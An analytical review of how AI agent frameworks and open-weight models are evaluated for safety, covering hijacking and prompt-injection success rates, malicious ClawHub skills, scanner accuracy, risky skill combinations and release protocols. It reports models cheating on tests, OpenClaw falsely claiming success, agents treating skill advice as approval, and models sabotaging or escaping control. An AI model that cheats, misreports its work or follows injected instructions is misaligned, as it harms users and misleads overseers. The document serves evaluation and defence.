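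Wei and colleagues also compared frameworks, using Claude Sonnet 4.6. Attacks succeeded 40.0% of the time in OpenClaw, 45.8% in NemoClaw and 48.6% in the smaller Nanobot. With 120 cases in each, the confidence interval for the 8.6-point difference between OpenClaw and Nanobot would run from about −4 to 21 points, so the difference may be noise. Comparing the frameworks case by case could narrow that interval. Within OpenClaw, attack success rates varied by 35 points between models. Niu and colleagues also found nearly identical results for OpenClaw and NemoClaw, and the large framework effect in their results came from SeClaw, which had removed features. It seems sensible to expect small differences between frameworks that work in much the same way.

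When *ClawSafety* replaced the named colleagues in its invented office with job titles, leaks of a planted secret fell from 100% to 47.5%. So two sandboxes that look equally realistic could easily give different results.

*SafeClawBench* tests whether agents can be judged by what they write. Tian and colleagues used 12,000 matched pairs of tests. In one test of each pair, the model could only answer in text, and in the other it had working tools in a sandbox.

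| | Harm in the sandbox | No harm in the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed to the attack in text | 56 | 1,778 |
| Did not agree in text | 291 | 9,875 |

Of the 347 harmful outcomes, 291 (84%) came from cases that had passed the text check, but about 85% of all cases passed it. The harm rate was 3.1% among cases that failed the text check and 2.9% among those that passed, so the text result was almost useless for predicting what would happen in the sandbox. This is partly because the text check and the sandbox test were separate runs with different prompts and tools, as Tian and colleagues stress, so the judge model didn't necessarily misread anything.

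The same study tested whether safety instructions in the prompt help. With one set of instructions, the share of answers in which models agreed to an attack fell by two-thirds, from 28% to 9%. The number of sandbox runs in which harm occurred fell by only about 39%, from 124 to 76 of 3,000. Such instructions help somewhat, but measuring only the models' text answers overstates the benefit.

Live testing also has limits. Evaluators can't let an agent empty a real person's bank account. Hu and colleagues ran their agent on a real computer but had it write its intended action to a file whenever a task required logging in. Live services also change, and evaluators have to restore the machine after every run. A sandbox allows thousands of identical trials, but it leaves out spam filters, fraud checks and anything else that might stop an attack in practice. SafeClawBench's sandbox doesn't run OpenClaw,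 so it can't reveal flaws in OpenClaw's own code.

Niu and colleagues compromised by running the real frameworks in containers that they discarded after each task, and simulating only the outside services, such as Gmail and Google Drive. Anyone can regenerate exactly the same 406 tasks. This looks like the best of the designs for comparing frameworks, preferably with a few live tests to check that the simulated services don't produce misleading results.

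### Cheating and hijacking across open and closed models

Agents can also misbehave when nobody is attacking them, for example by cheating on a task. The security company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in early December 2026 to compare models on 17 tests of such misbehavior. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs across 25 scenarios. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs. Open-weight models from NVIDIA, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst.

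Two closed models also did very badly, with xAI's Grok 4.7 cheating in 50.9% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, so closed weights evidently don't prevent cheating. A good result on one test also doesn't predict a good result on another, even among one company's models. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon had the best results on hijacking, with attackers succeeding 2.3% and 2.5% of the time.

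The highest reported hijacking rates are for open-weight models. Attackers succeeded against NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a 64.7% success rate against Kimi K3.1 Pro. NVIDIA helped develop 12 of the 17 tests, but it didn't use any influence it had on the results to protect its own model.

The attacker had up to 15 attempts, which makes these hijacking rates look worse than single-attempt rates from other studies. If the attempts were independent, a rate of 94.3% would correspond to about 17% per attempt, 64.7% to about 7%, and 2.3% to less than 0.2%. Nemotron's 94.3% therefore can't be compared directly with the 75% that *ClawSafety* reports for its weakest model.

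Gray Swan's earlier work suggests that even the low figures depend on how hard attackers try. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a competition the company ran with UK AISI, CAISI and several developers. The 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models without the user noticing, and they succeeded at least once against every model. A rate of 2.3% within 15 attempts is a good result against a casual attacker, but it is much less reassuring when an attacker can try 10,000 times.

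Cheating rates also vary with the test. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model UK AISI tested tried to cheat at least sometimes on its hacking tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 12.6% of tests. UK AISI counts any action that is out of bounds or explicitly forbidden, even if it fails, whereas Gray Swan counts the use of loopholes to score well without doing the task. Because of these differences, the 12.6% and 0.8% rates can't be used to measure OpenAI's progress from one model to the next.

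The tracker is still a reasonable place to start for someone choosing an open-weight model to host. Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter argues that such users need to know how a model behaves by default, because they may be running it with no other protection. But Gray Swan measured the rates in its own test set-up, and Niu's results for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 suggest that a different framework could change the models' ranking as well as their scores.

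### The framework and the capability score

The framework affects an agent's performance as well as its safety. *ClawArena* (Ji, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can keep track of a situation while the evidence changes and sources disagree. In one case, a message gives a service's downtime as four minutes, but a monitoring log shows 47. The benchmark's 12 scenarios contain 337 rounds of questions and tasks, and software checks every answer.

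With GPT-5.1 as the model, scores differed by up to 24 points across five frameworks. Across 18 models, they differed by up to 29 points. Ji and colleagues conclude that the model matters more, but the gap between best and worst usually grows as more candidates are compared, so 24 points among five frameworks is arguably more notable than 29 among 18 models. Three of the models, all from Anthropic, ran in Anthropic's own framework, Claude Code, because they didn't work with OpenClaw, so the 29 points may include some effect of the framework.

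The score is an unusual one. Half of it is the share of rounds the agent gets right, T. The other half rewards long runs of correct answers and penalizes long runs of wrong ones. If an agent gets S rounds right in k unbroken runs, and F rounds wrong in j unbroken runs, out of N in total, its score is

½ [ T + (S − k)/(N − 1) × (1 − (F − j)/(N − 1)) ].

An agent that gets six of ten rounds right scores 0.49 if the six come first and the four failures follow. It scores 0.36 if the four failures are scattered singly among the correct answers, splitting them into five separate runs. The scores differ by 13 points even though accuracy is 60% in both cases, so a 24-point gap between frameworks is not necessarily a 24-point gap in accuracy. MetaClaw, a framework that adds learned skills on top of OpenClaw, mainly made the agent more consistent without lowering its accuracy.

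Because the framework comparison used only GPT-5.1, it doesn't show which framework would suit GLM-5.2. But it does suggest that when CAISI runs every model in the same simple agent program, a model that depends heavily on its framework to plan and remember will look weaker than it would in everyday use.

The choice of framework matters most when testing for dangerous capabilities, since attackers can pick whichever one works best. With a better framework, gpt-oss and GLM-5.2 might have completed some of the hacking attempts they failed to finish, so evaluators estimating worst-case capability should search over frameworks as well as changes to the weights.

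## Add-ons, settings and updates in deployed agents

After an evaluator tests an agent, its owner keeps changing it by installing skills, widening permissions, switching models and accepting updates. Some changes don't need the owner's decision. OpenClaw can choose between models according to performance, cost or availability, as Wang, Ba and colleagues explain in *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026). An agent that passed its tests with Claude Opus 4.6 might handle some requests with GPT-5.4, which had more than three times Opus 4.6's attack success rate in Niu's tests of OpenClaw.

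Updates alone would make most results out of date. *Case Study* (2026), an OpenClaw deployment guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), reports more than 100 releases by April 27. That is at least one every day and a half since the software first appeared. An evaluation that took three weeks, as CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 did, would be about 14 releases behind when it came out.

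### Counting OpenClaw's flaws

IMDA also reports that in late April the tracking site OpenCVE listed over 400 CVEs (numbered public records of security flaws) for OpenClaw. More than 100 were rated High severity, and more than 10 were rated Critical, which covers flaws that could let a remote attacker take full control without logging in.

Other totals from the same spring look very different. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *ASTELD*, cite public trackers that listed over 100 advisories and over 10 CVEs by April, and note that vendors using different counting rules reached larger totals. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) gives 470 advisories between January 31 and April 15. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) gives 602 by May 15.

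None of these totals measures how safe the current version is. OpenClaw's developers have fixed many of the flaws, and the totals also rise when more people look for them. A single coordinated audit produced 73 of the 470 advisories. An operator needs to know which flaws affect the installed version.

The security company Trail of Bits later found 24 vulnerabilities, two rated High and none Critical, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026). OpenClaw fixed them in version 2026.8.1 and in 2026.7.33, a long-term support release. One recurring problem was a mismatch between what the software checked at the start of a task and what the agent then did. The fixes don't protect owners who haven't updated, and the audit doesn't cover code added since.

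An agent's settings matter as much as its version. OpenClaw 2.0, released in late August, has a new sandbox for untrusted code, but it is off by default, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026). Results from a test with the sandbox on apply only to copies whose owners have turned it on.

### Vulnerable skills and malicious skills

A vulnerable skill has a flaw that an attacker could exploit, although its author meant no harm. An example is a skill that tells the agent to follow comments on a code project where any stranger can comment. A malicious skill is designed to do harm. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skill that summarizes spreadsheets and has the agent upload the file to an outside address, supposedly as a validation step. A vulnerable skill's author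 can fix the flaw, but a registry should remove a malicious skill, and anyone who ran it should assume that the attacker has their passwords.

Figures for vulnerable skills are easy to confuse with figures for malicious ones. Cisco reported that 26% of about 31,000 public skills had at least one vulnerability, according to the survey by Wang and colleagues. The security company Koi Security found 341 malicious skills on ClawHub on February 1, 2026, about 12% of the 2,857 it examined, and 824 by February 16. Some were disguised as video downloaders or cryptocurrency trackers and installed a program that steals data from Macs. Li and colleagues cite a later total of 1,184. ClawHub was growing quickly, so these totals don't show whether the share of malicious skills rose.

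Copies also inflate such counts. *Technical Report* (2026) describes 76 malicious skills that its researchers confirmed by hand, but they counted a skill again each time somebody republished it under a new name. When Yang and colleagues removed duplicates from a published collection of 703 skills reported as malicious, 193 were left. They judged 148 of those to be malicious and the rest to be harmless, risky without bad intent, or too unclear to classify.

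### What ClawHub's scanners miss

*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) covers all 65,175 skills listed on ClawHub on June 22, nearly twice as many as in March. Users had left no stars or comments on 78% of them. Yet 85% of the skills that the researchers' software could read contained text suggesting sensitive abilities, such as running commands or using the network. With so little human review, users depend heavily on ClawHub's automated scanners.

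Three scanners each gave a verdict on the same 61,990 skills. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of them, but all three flagged only 446, so the scanners disagreed on 23,702 skills, or 38%.

To find out which scanner was right, two reviewers judged 180 skills without seeing the scanners' verdicts, then resolved their disagreements. They decided that 69 needed closer human review. The table gives the results, weighted to represent the 276 skills the researchers sampled from.

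| Scanner | Share of concerning skills it flagged | Share of its flags the reviewers agreed with | Share of acceptable skills it left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model scanner | 61% | 67% | 81% |
| Static analysis (matching known patterns) | 22% | 75% | 95% |
| VirusTotal | 25% | 51% | 85% |

Using all three scanners would not solve the problem, because the reviewers had concerns about 24% of the skills that none of them had flagged. Those concerns included privacy and financial risks, so the skills were not necessarily attacks. The 276 skills were also unusual, because the researchers could include only those whose files still matched a copy archived in March. The results are good evidence that a clean scan gives little assurance that a skill is safe, but they can't be used to estimate how many dangerous skills ClawHub contains.

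The scanners give different results partly because they check for different things. An antivirus engine can recognize a known virus, but not a plain English sentence that gives an agent too much authority. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared VirusTotal, which combines about 70 antivirus engines, with NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which examines a skill's instructions and the abilities it declares. VirusTotal flagged 73% of the skills that ClawHub's own automated review called malicious, and SkillSpector flagged 7%. Of the skills that the review called suspicious, VirusTotal flagged 13% and SkillSpector flagged 75%.

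Yang and colleagues tested six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. ClawHub's own rule-based scanner never blocked a harmless skill, but it caught only 7.4% of the malicious ones. The best scanner, which ran on the open-weight model Qwen3.6, caught 93.0% of the malicious skills and blocked 6.3% of the harmless ones.

Even that error rate is a problem for a large registry. If 1% of 65,000 skills were malicious, the best scanner would catch about 605 of the 650 but also block about 4,050 harmless ones, so nearly seven out of eight blocked skills would be harmless. Someone would have to review every blocked skill, or users would learn to ignore the warnings.

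Many of the errors came from misjudging context. One scanner blocked a phone-call skill for sending a key to the service that had issued it, which is a normal part of logging in. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard missed malicious skills 412 times across three models, and in 324 of those cases it had detected the threat and then dismissed it. Its F1 score also depended on the underlying model. On one set of real skills, it scored 0.79 with Qwen3.6 and 0.16 with DeepSeek V4. A registry that changes its scanner's model therefore needs to test the scanner again.

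### Reading, running and checking the publisher

A reviewer who reads a skill's instructions and code can see what that version contains, including a concealed upload or a request for more access than the task needs, but not what the skill will download later. Many skills install other software, and Yang and colleagues point out that reviewers can't judge an installation command without inspecting the code it fetches.

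Running a skill in isolation shows what the agent does with it. *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a testing tool that records which tools an agent uses and in what order. It rewrites hostile instructions, keeps the versions that lead to new behavior, and tries again. Starting from ten malicious skills, it found a version that worked on OpenClaw for all ten with Kimi K2.5 and for nine with Opus 4.6. An evaluator who tried only the original wording could have missed some of these. But even a long series of runs can miss a skill that does harm only on a certain date or with a certain file. Koc and colleagues consider this kind of test the most accurate signal of risk, but expensive enough to be hard to apply to a whole registry.

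Checking the publisher shows who is responsible for a skill. IMDA advises using skills with public source code and a known publisher or verifiable build records. This makes impersonation harder, but honest publishers also make mistakes. A known OpenClaw maintainer published a skill for controlling Roku televisions that also accepted commands through Telegram, without clear limits on who could send them. Koc and colleagues regard it as a genuine skill with poor disclosure. Nearly every ClawHub listing names an owner, so a named owner is weak evidence that a skill is safe.

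Even when all three checks are sound, they can leave out the user's other skills, permissions and files, which only a test of the finished deployment covers.

### Safe alone, unsafe together

Suppose one skill can read files and another can send data over the network. A safety rule forbids any skill from doing both, because it could then leak private documents. Let A and B be the sets of abilities of the two skills, and F the forbidden combination. Then

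F ⊄ A and F ⊄ B, but F ⊆ A ∪ B.

Two skills can each pass a check on their own, but an agent with both can read a file and send it away. *Runaway Reaction* (2026) proves a general version of this result, so no check of single skills can rule out a dangerous combination. The converse does hold, because if the combined set lacks a capability, each skill must lack it too.

In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured how common the problem is. They took 651 ClawHub skills that had each passed when checked alone and tested all 211,575 possible pairs for ten forbidden combinations. Software flagged 22% of the pairs. After people checked a sample, the researchers estimated that 18% of the flagged combinations were real risks. Making some assumptions about how the risks overlap, they estimated that about 4% of all pairs were risky. An agent with forty skills chosen at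 random from the 651 would have 780 pairs, about 30 of them risky.

A risky pair doesn't necessarily lead to harm. The researchers asked models directly to use such a pair to download and run a suspicious program. Claude Haiku 4.5 at least began the download in all 39 trials, Opus 4.7 downloaded the program but didn't run it, and Sonnet 4.6 refused. In a further test, compliance was highest with no skills installed. The agent's basic tools were evidently enough to carry out the request, so the experiment is better evidence about the models than about the skills.

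*Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (Xie, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence that combinations of skills matter. It counted an attack as successful only if it changed something in a simulated environment. Attacks succeeded up to 33.6% of the time when one skill found a target and another could act on it, but almost never when the skills were used alone. In another test, a skill only offered advice, such as a note that a request appeared to be documented. Agents then approved risky actions 27.0% of the time, up from 15.7%, because they treated the advice as permission.

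### Testing an agent that cleans up a folder

IMDA asks deployers to set pass and fail criteria and then test the finished agent. It also asks them to attempt forbidden actions, because a restriction that appears in the settings may not be in force. Deployers should confirm that the agent stops for human approval, including in the middle of a long task, and check what it does when the person says no. They should also test it against hidden instructions, especially if it uses third-party skills.

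One of IMDA's examples is an agent asked to "clean up the folder". The agent should pause, show what it intends to delete and wait for approval. A deployer could build a test around this with a folder of 20 files: ten duplicates, nine documents worth keeping and a text file with a hidden instruction to delete everything at once. A neighboring folder would be off limits. The deployer would record a hash of every file and write down these criteria:

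1. The agent lists the files it wants to delete before deleting any.
2. If the person refuses, every file stays as it was.
3. If the person approves, only the listed files disappear.
4. The neighboring folder doesn't change, even when the tester asks the agent to tidy it too.
5. After a restart, the log still shows every action and approval.

The tester should compare the hashes instead of relying on the agent's report, since Hu and colleagues found that OpenClaw sometimes falsely claimed success. An installation with default settings would fail the fifth criterion because, according to IMDA, OpenClaw writes its logs to a temporary folder that the computer clears at every restart. Without durable logs, an owner who finds a document missing a week later may be unable to tell whether the agent deleted it.

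The same test should also run as the last step of a longer job, because an agent may lose track of an instruction to ask for approval first. IMDA recommends enforcing approval outside the model, through a permission gate that the agent can't change.

One clean run proves little. If an agent passes n independent runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

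at 95% confidence. That is 14% after 20 runs and 1% after 300. A failure rate of 1% may be fine for duplicate photos but not for a company's accounts.

If the owner then installs a skill that finds unused files and labels them "safe to remove", the agent might treat the label as approval, as the agents did in the tests by Xie and colleagues. The earlier 300 passes wouldn't cover this, so the deployer has to run the test again. Since nobody will repeat every test for 100 releases, a script could run the folder test after each update, and the deployer could run the full set only for a new model, skill or permission. IMDA also advises installing security fixes promptly, so staying on the tested version isn't a good alternative.

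### What surveys of exposed copies can show

Outsiders can't see which skills a private agent has, what its memory files contain, which permissions its owner has granted or whether its approval setting is on. They also can't count the copies of an agent that lack a given fix. The best substitute is to scan the internet for copies that respond.

Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports 21,639 copies of OpenClaw exposed to the internet on January 31, 2026, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. Most still required an access token, so not everyone who found one could use it. Censys searched for pages with either of the project's two previous names in the title, so it would have missed any copy that already used the new name.

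Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* describes a SecurityScorecard scan that also checked versions. The scan found 12,812 copies on which an attacker could run code remotely. This is roughly a minimum for the number of unpatched copies, because scans miss copies that accept connections only from their own computer, which is OpenClaw's default, and the many that owners reach remotely through a private tunnel.

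Trends in exposure are harder to interpret. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) compares SecurityScorecard's February peak of 135,000 with Censys's count of 63,070 on March 31, and takes the drop as a sign that owners responded to warnings. That may be right, but the two figures come from different companies' scans. CyberDesserts also notes that an owner who closes the port disappears from the count without changing what the agent can do. A falling count could mean that owners installed the fixes, or only that they hid vulnerable copies from the scanners.

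Xiong and Zhang counted 62 million skill downloads from ClawHub, but a download doesn't show that anyone still uses the skill. They left out the registry's installation figures because those undercount installations. During their study, ClawHub's public archive of skill files went offline and the text of user comments disappeared from the site, so researchers repeating the study now depend on copies saved earlier.

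## Evaluation protocols proposed for open releases

An evaluation protocol is a plan for deciding whether to release a model, written before anyone has seen the test results. The developer decides which versions of the model to test, which tests to run, who will run them, and which results would stop the release. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard for releasing weights, so one company could publish a model that another would have considered too dangerous. Several developers and research groups have since proposed protocols, and most are clearer about what to test than about which results would stop a release.

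### One model family in 37

Developers of open models have usually estimated possible harm by reporting how often the model refuses unsafe requests, according to OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks*. This method tests only the version the developer released.

Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* that most current evaluation practices, designed for closed models, miss risks specific to open ones. They propose four "proportional evaluation" approaches (PE1 to PE4). They also reviewed how developers had evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 to April 2026. Only one family met all four approaches, and most met none.

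"Most" means at least 19 families, so at most 17 met some of the four but not all. The review covers how developers tested their models, so a poor result doesn't show that a model is dangerous. A developer that tested carefully but published nothing would probably do badly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also describes testing under malicious fine-tuning as uncommon, but it cites this review, so it isn't separate confirmation. The review ended before the releases of GLM-5.2, Inkling, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, so it can't show whether practice has improved since.

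### What developers asked before releasing

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to reach the level OpenAI classifies as High in biology and chemistry or in hacking. It also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. OpenAI reports that its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model stayed below High in both areas. OpenAI also reports that the release would not significantly advance open models' abilities in biology.

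Asking both questions is useful because a fixed limit like High catches the gradual build-up that comparisons with existing models can miss. But both answers were no for gpt-oss, so the case doesn't show what to do when a modified model reaches High and an older open model has already done so.

Thinking Machines relied more on comparison when it tested Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small. Its own tests covered the models' knowledge of weapons and hacking, their ability to apply it, and misuse when they had tools. It also tested harmful prompts in text, images and audio across 17 languages, pairing them with similar but harmless prompts. The harmless prompts are a sensible addition because a model could otherwise get a perfect score by refusing everything.

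Four outside organizations had early access to Inkling:

| Tester | Subject |
|---|---|
| Scale AI | Breaches of the company's rules for the model's behavior |
| Handshake AI | Suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety |
| FAR.AI | Help with weapons and hacking |
| Apollo Research | Scheming, sabotage, and whether the model notices it is being tested |

They found no capability in Inkling that would meaningfully raise real-world risk above that of existing open models. Where they compared safeguards, they did not find Inkling's to be meaningfully weaker.

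Thinking Machines also fine-tuned copies of Inkling to comply with harmful requests, and the copies gave no new help with weapons or hacking. The company presents this as a study of worst-case capabilities, but it trained the copies to comply, not to be better at hacking. OpenAI tried both kinds of training with gpt-oss. The Inkling result is closer to what an abliterated copy, whose refusals have been removed by editing the weights, would show.

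Thinking Machines says its approach is not yet a complete release standard. Its rule is to choose the most open option the evidence supports, perhaps starting with monitored access for a few users and moving toward open weights. It has not yet decided what evidence would justify each move or what would halt one. One intermediate stage is hosted fine-tuning, in which customers train the model on their own data while the provider keeps the weights and can revoke access. This is a good idea, but the company has an interest in recommending it because it runs such a service, Tinker.

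*Apertus 1.5* describes a much simpler protocol, in which the Swiss team's safety and security lead reads the findings on each release candidate and recommends for or against release. The outside testers included the Cyber-Defence Campus of the Swiss defense ministry, which assessed overall risk, and the two specialist organizations that tested for weapons and hacking risks. The team also used abliterated copies, which have their refusal behavior removed, to test for disinformation and help with child sexual abuse. Readers can see who made the recommendation and which copies that person had evidence about, which is more than most developers disclose.

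Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* starts from catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, and loss of control. Meta applies the same standards to frontier models whether it publishes their weights, offers controlled access or keeps them closed. So far its return to open weights has been modest. Its new open model scores 35 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 57 for the closed Muse Spark 1.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026). Deciding whether to publish weights will get harder, because Meta still planned to publish those of Muse Spark 1.2 and had not decided on version 1.3, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*.

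### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

Tse and colleagues' November 2026 framework covers open releases in the most detail. It applies only to models whose risky abilities approach or match the frontier, and developers using it judge four things together.

For an open model that is good at finding software flaws, the deployment environment (E) is every setting in which people might run it, including private servers that nobody oversees. The threat sources (T) range from ordinary users with published jailbreaks to groups with as much money and expertise as a developer, and also include human error and misalignment in the model. Enabling capability (C) is what a well-resourced group could get out of the weights by fine-tuning them. Societal resilience (R) is how well people can withstand and recover from the resulting attacks, for example by patching quickly. A release crosses the threshold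 when E, T and C together exceed R.

Tse and colleagues want a holistic judgment instead of a separate test for each dimension. This makes sense because a skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and republish it for people with no skill. An evaluator who assessed each group of users separately would miss that. But Tse and colleagues provide no scale for any of the four dimensions, so two careful evaluators could look at the same results and disagree about whether the model has crossed the threshold.

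A more precise description of the attacker would help. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* describes an attacker by technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organization, infrastructure, money and time. Evaluators would fix all six before testing starts, as medical researchers write down their analysis plan before a trial. Readers can dispute an assumption like "five experienced programmers with rented servers, $50,000 and six months" more easily than one like "well-resourced actors", because it is clearer what the first rules out.

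### Lower thresholds for open models

Tse and colleagues argue that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of released capability than a closed one. They give no numbers, but some simple arithmetic shows the reasoning. Suppose a closed model reaches a warning level when it scores c on a hacking test. If modification can add g points to an open model's score, and the lack of monitoring and account bans justifies a further safety margin of m points, the open model reaches the same warning level at a released score of

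c − g − m.

With c = 75, g = 14 and m = 10, the limit is 51. An evaluator who has already modified the model and measured the result should subtract only m, which gives a limit of 65. Subtracting g as well would count the modification twice, an easy mistake when a protocol calls for both worst-case testing and lower thresholds.

The same arithmetic suggests that Meta's single standard for open and closed models could work if it means that a given catastrophe is equally unacceptable however Meta releases the model. An open model would then reach the limit at a lower test score, because attackers can do more with it. If Meta instead set the same test score as the limit for both, the standard would be too lax for open models.

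### Green, yellow and red

The framework sorts models into three zones. In the green zone, the developer can publish the weights if the risk is broadly acceptable even from uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned copies. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts or stages the release, for instance by giving vetted researchers access first. A model that crosses a red line stays unreleased until the developer re-evaluates it. The red lines, and the yellow lines that serve as early warnings, come from a companion framework by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI.

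For a closed model, a developer can usually manage a yellow-zone risk by checking users' identities and filtering requests. The developer can't enforce either measure once the weights are public, so the remaining risk depends largely on whether the model's safety training lasts. TamperBench's results suggest that it won't, so it is realistic for now to assume that a yellow-zone model will lose its refusals after release. In practice, a yellow-zone result therefore means withholding the weights until something else, such as better defenses, lowers the risk.

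The amount of testing depends on how the model compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them gets the most intensive evaluation, with a third-party audit and continuous monitoring afterward. A model at the same level gets standardized tests, and one well below gets lighter measures. This seems the wrong comparison for deciding how much to test. Kimi K3 would not have needed a third-party audit in July 2026, despite being a clear advance on earlier open models. If open models keep trailing closed ones by several months, hardly any release will need one.

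Tse and colleagues also wrongly describe tampering tests as providing "tighter upper bounds" on worst-case behavior. The best score from the attacks tried so far is only a lower bound. A developer who took the phrase literally might treat that score as a maximum and approve a model too readily.

One of the framework's strengths is that it specifies when to re-test. A developer should re-test the affected parts after any material change to the training data, later training methods, architecture, tool use and agent abilities, or mode of release. Moving a model from a hosted service to public weights would therefore require new tests even if the weights had not changed. However, the rule applies only to changes the developer makes, and most changes to open-weight models are made by other people.

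### The case for including loss of control

Loss of control means an AI system acting outside human direction in ways that people can't readily stop. Tse and colleagues leave it out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. They would add it if such evidence appeared.

Recent incidents give that position some support. OpenAI's own models, not downloaded ones, broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and two closed models had very high cheating rates on Gray Swan's tracker.

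A critic could object to this comparison because publishing a model that tends to sabotage its work creates a risk even if a hosted version would be just as bad. The developer of the hosted version could also read the logs, correct the model or withdraw it. Tse and colleagues themselves stress that open developers lose those powers, and they warn that fine-tuning by the community can produce unpredictable new behavior.

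The evidence they are waiting for may also be slow to arrive, because nobody sees what a private copy does and a misbehaving one could go unreported for a long time. Little evidence of harm from open models is therefore consistent with little harm, but also with some harm that few people witnessed.

The framework isn't consistent on the point, either. Its red lines, borrowed from the companion document, include loss of control, so a model that crossed one would have to be held back. Tse and colleagues also want developers to disclose how they monitor a model's internal reasoning, because a model might form a harmful intent while its visible answers remain compliant. Yet a developer who worked only from the framework's list of risks would have no reason to test for either problem. Thinking Machines had Apollo Research run such tests on Inkling. On balance the critic seems right, and adding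 a few tests takes little work.

### GLM-5.3's two weeks

Tse and colleagues present Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged release. Citing the risk of misuse, Z.ai first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then widened access through its own service. It published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations and preparations. The process was quick. Z.ai had planned a delay of only two weeks, and Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, lists the open weights under August.

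Casper and colleagues expect a developer to watch for unexpected uses during such a period, while access is still limited, and to change its safeguards or plans in response. But Tse and colleagues, three of whose eight contributors work at Z.ai, don't name the security partners, report their findings or mention any result that would have stopped the release of the weights. Without that information, an outsider can't tell whether the model was released because it passed a test or would have been released after the delay regardless.

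A delay between announcing a model and publishing its weights is weak evidence of safety testing. The research firm RedMonk found that these delays have been growing, and that the reasons for them have shifted from safety review to commercial judgment, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. Meta published Llama 2's weights on the day it announced the model, but published Llama 3.1's weights 96 days after announcing it.

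Some of the most informative results on GLM-5.3 came after the release, including CAISI's assessment. At the end of October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working one-click exploits for six releases. The fixes were public in the code, but users had not yet received them in an update. This ability is dangerous to make available to everyone, because defenders can't publish a fix without also showing attackers where the flaw was.

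Z.ai's partners may have seen signs of this in August and judged the risk acceptable. Or they may not have had time to look, since CAISI needed more than two weeks to assess GLM-5.2 without modifying it.

Staging also gives defenders time to prepare. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the lag between closed and open models as a preparation period, in which defenders can use the best closed systems before similar abilities become available without safeguards. If GLM-5.3 was four months behind, as CAISI estimated, Z.ai's two-week staging lengthened that period by roughly an eighth. The extra time was useful, especially to partners who could try the model itself, but few organizations can overhaul their security in two weeks.

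The middle stage could be longer or permanent. Özcan and colleagues suggest that developers might one day release some weights only to verified users for approved purposes, and Tse and colleagues list controlled downloads among the options for the yellow zone. This would let researchers study the weights directly, but a single leak would make them public.

### The protocols side by side

| | OpenAI for gpt-oss | Thinking Machines for Inkling | Swiss team for Apertus 1.5 | Tse and colleagues |
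|---|---|---|---|---|
| What developers test | Biology and hacking | Weapons, hacking, general misuse, vulnerable users, loss of control | Weapons, hacking, disinformation, child sexual abuse | Misuse and accidents |
| Modifications covered | Removing refusals, then training in biology or hacking | Training to comply | Abliteration | Fine-tuning, steering, editing, pruning, quantization, distillation, merging, backdoors |
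| Who tests | OpenAI, with outsiders reviewing the method | The company and four outside organizations | The team and three outside organizations | The developer, plus an outside audit for models beyond the closed frontier |
| What triggers a re-test | One study before release | Still to be decided | Each new release candidate | Material changes to data, training, architecture, agent abilities or release mode |
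| What would count against release | Reaching High, or a significant advance in biology | Material risk beyond existing open models; firm stop conditions to follow | One serious and likely risk | Crossing a red line |

Tse and colleagues cover the widest range of modifications, but they don't report applying all of them to any one model. OpenAI tried fewer kinds and pushed them much further. OpenAI's approach is more informative for a model near the frontier, because one well-funded attempt to train a model in hacking reveals more than eight quick ones. The Swiss test suits a small model from a public institution that couldn't afford OpenAI's.

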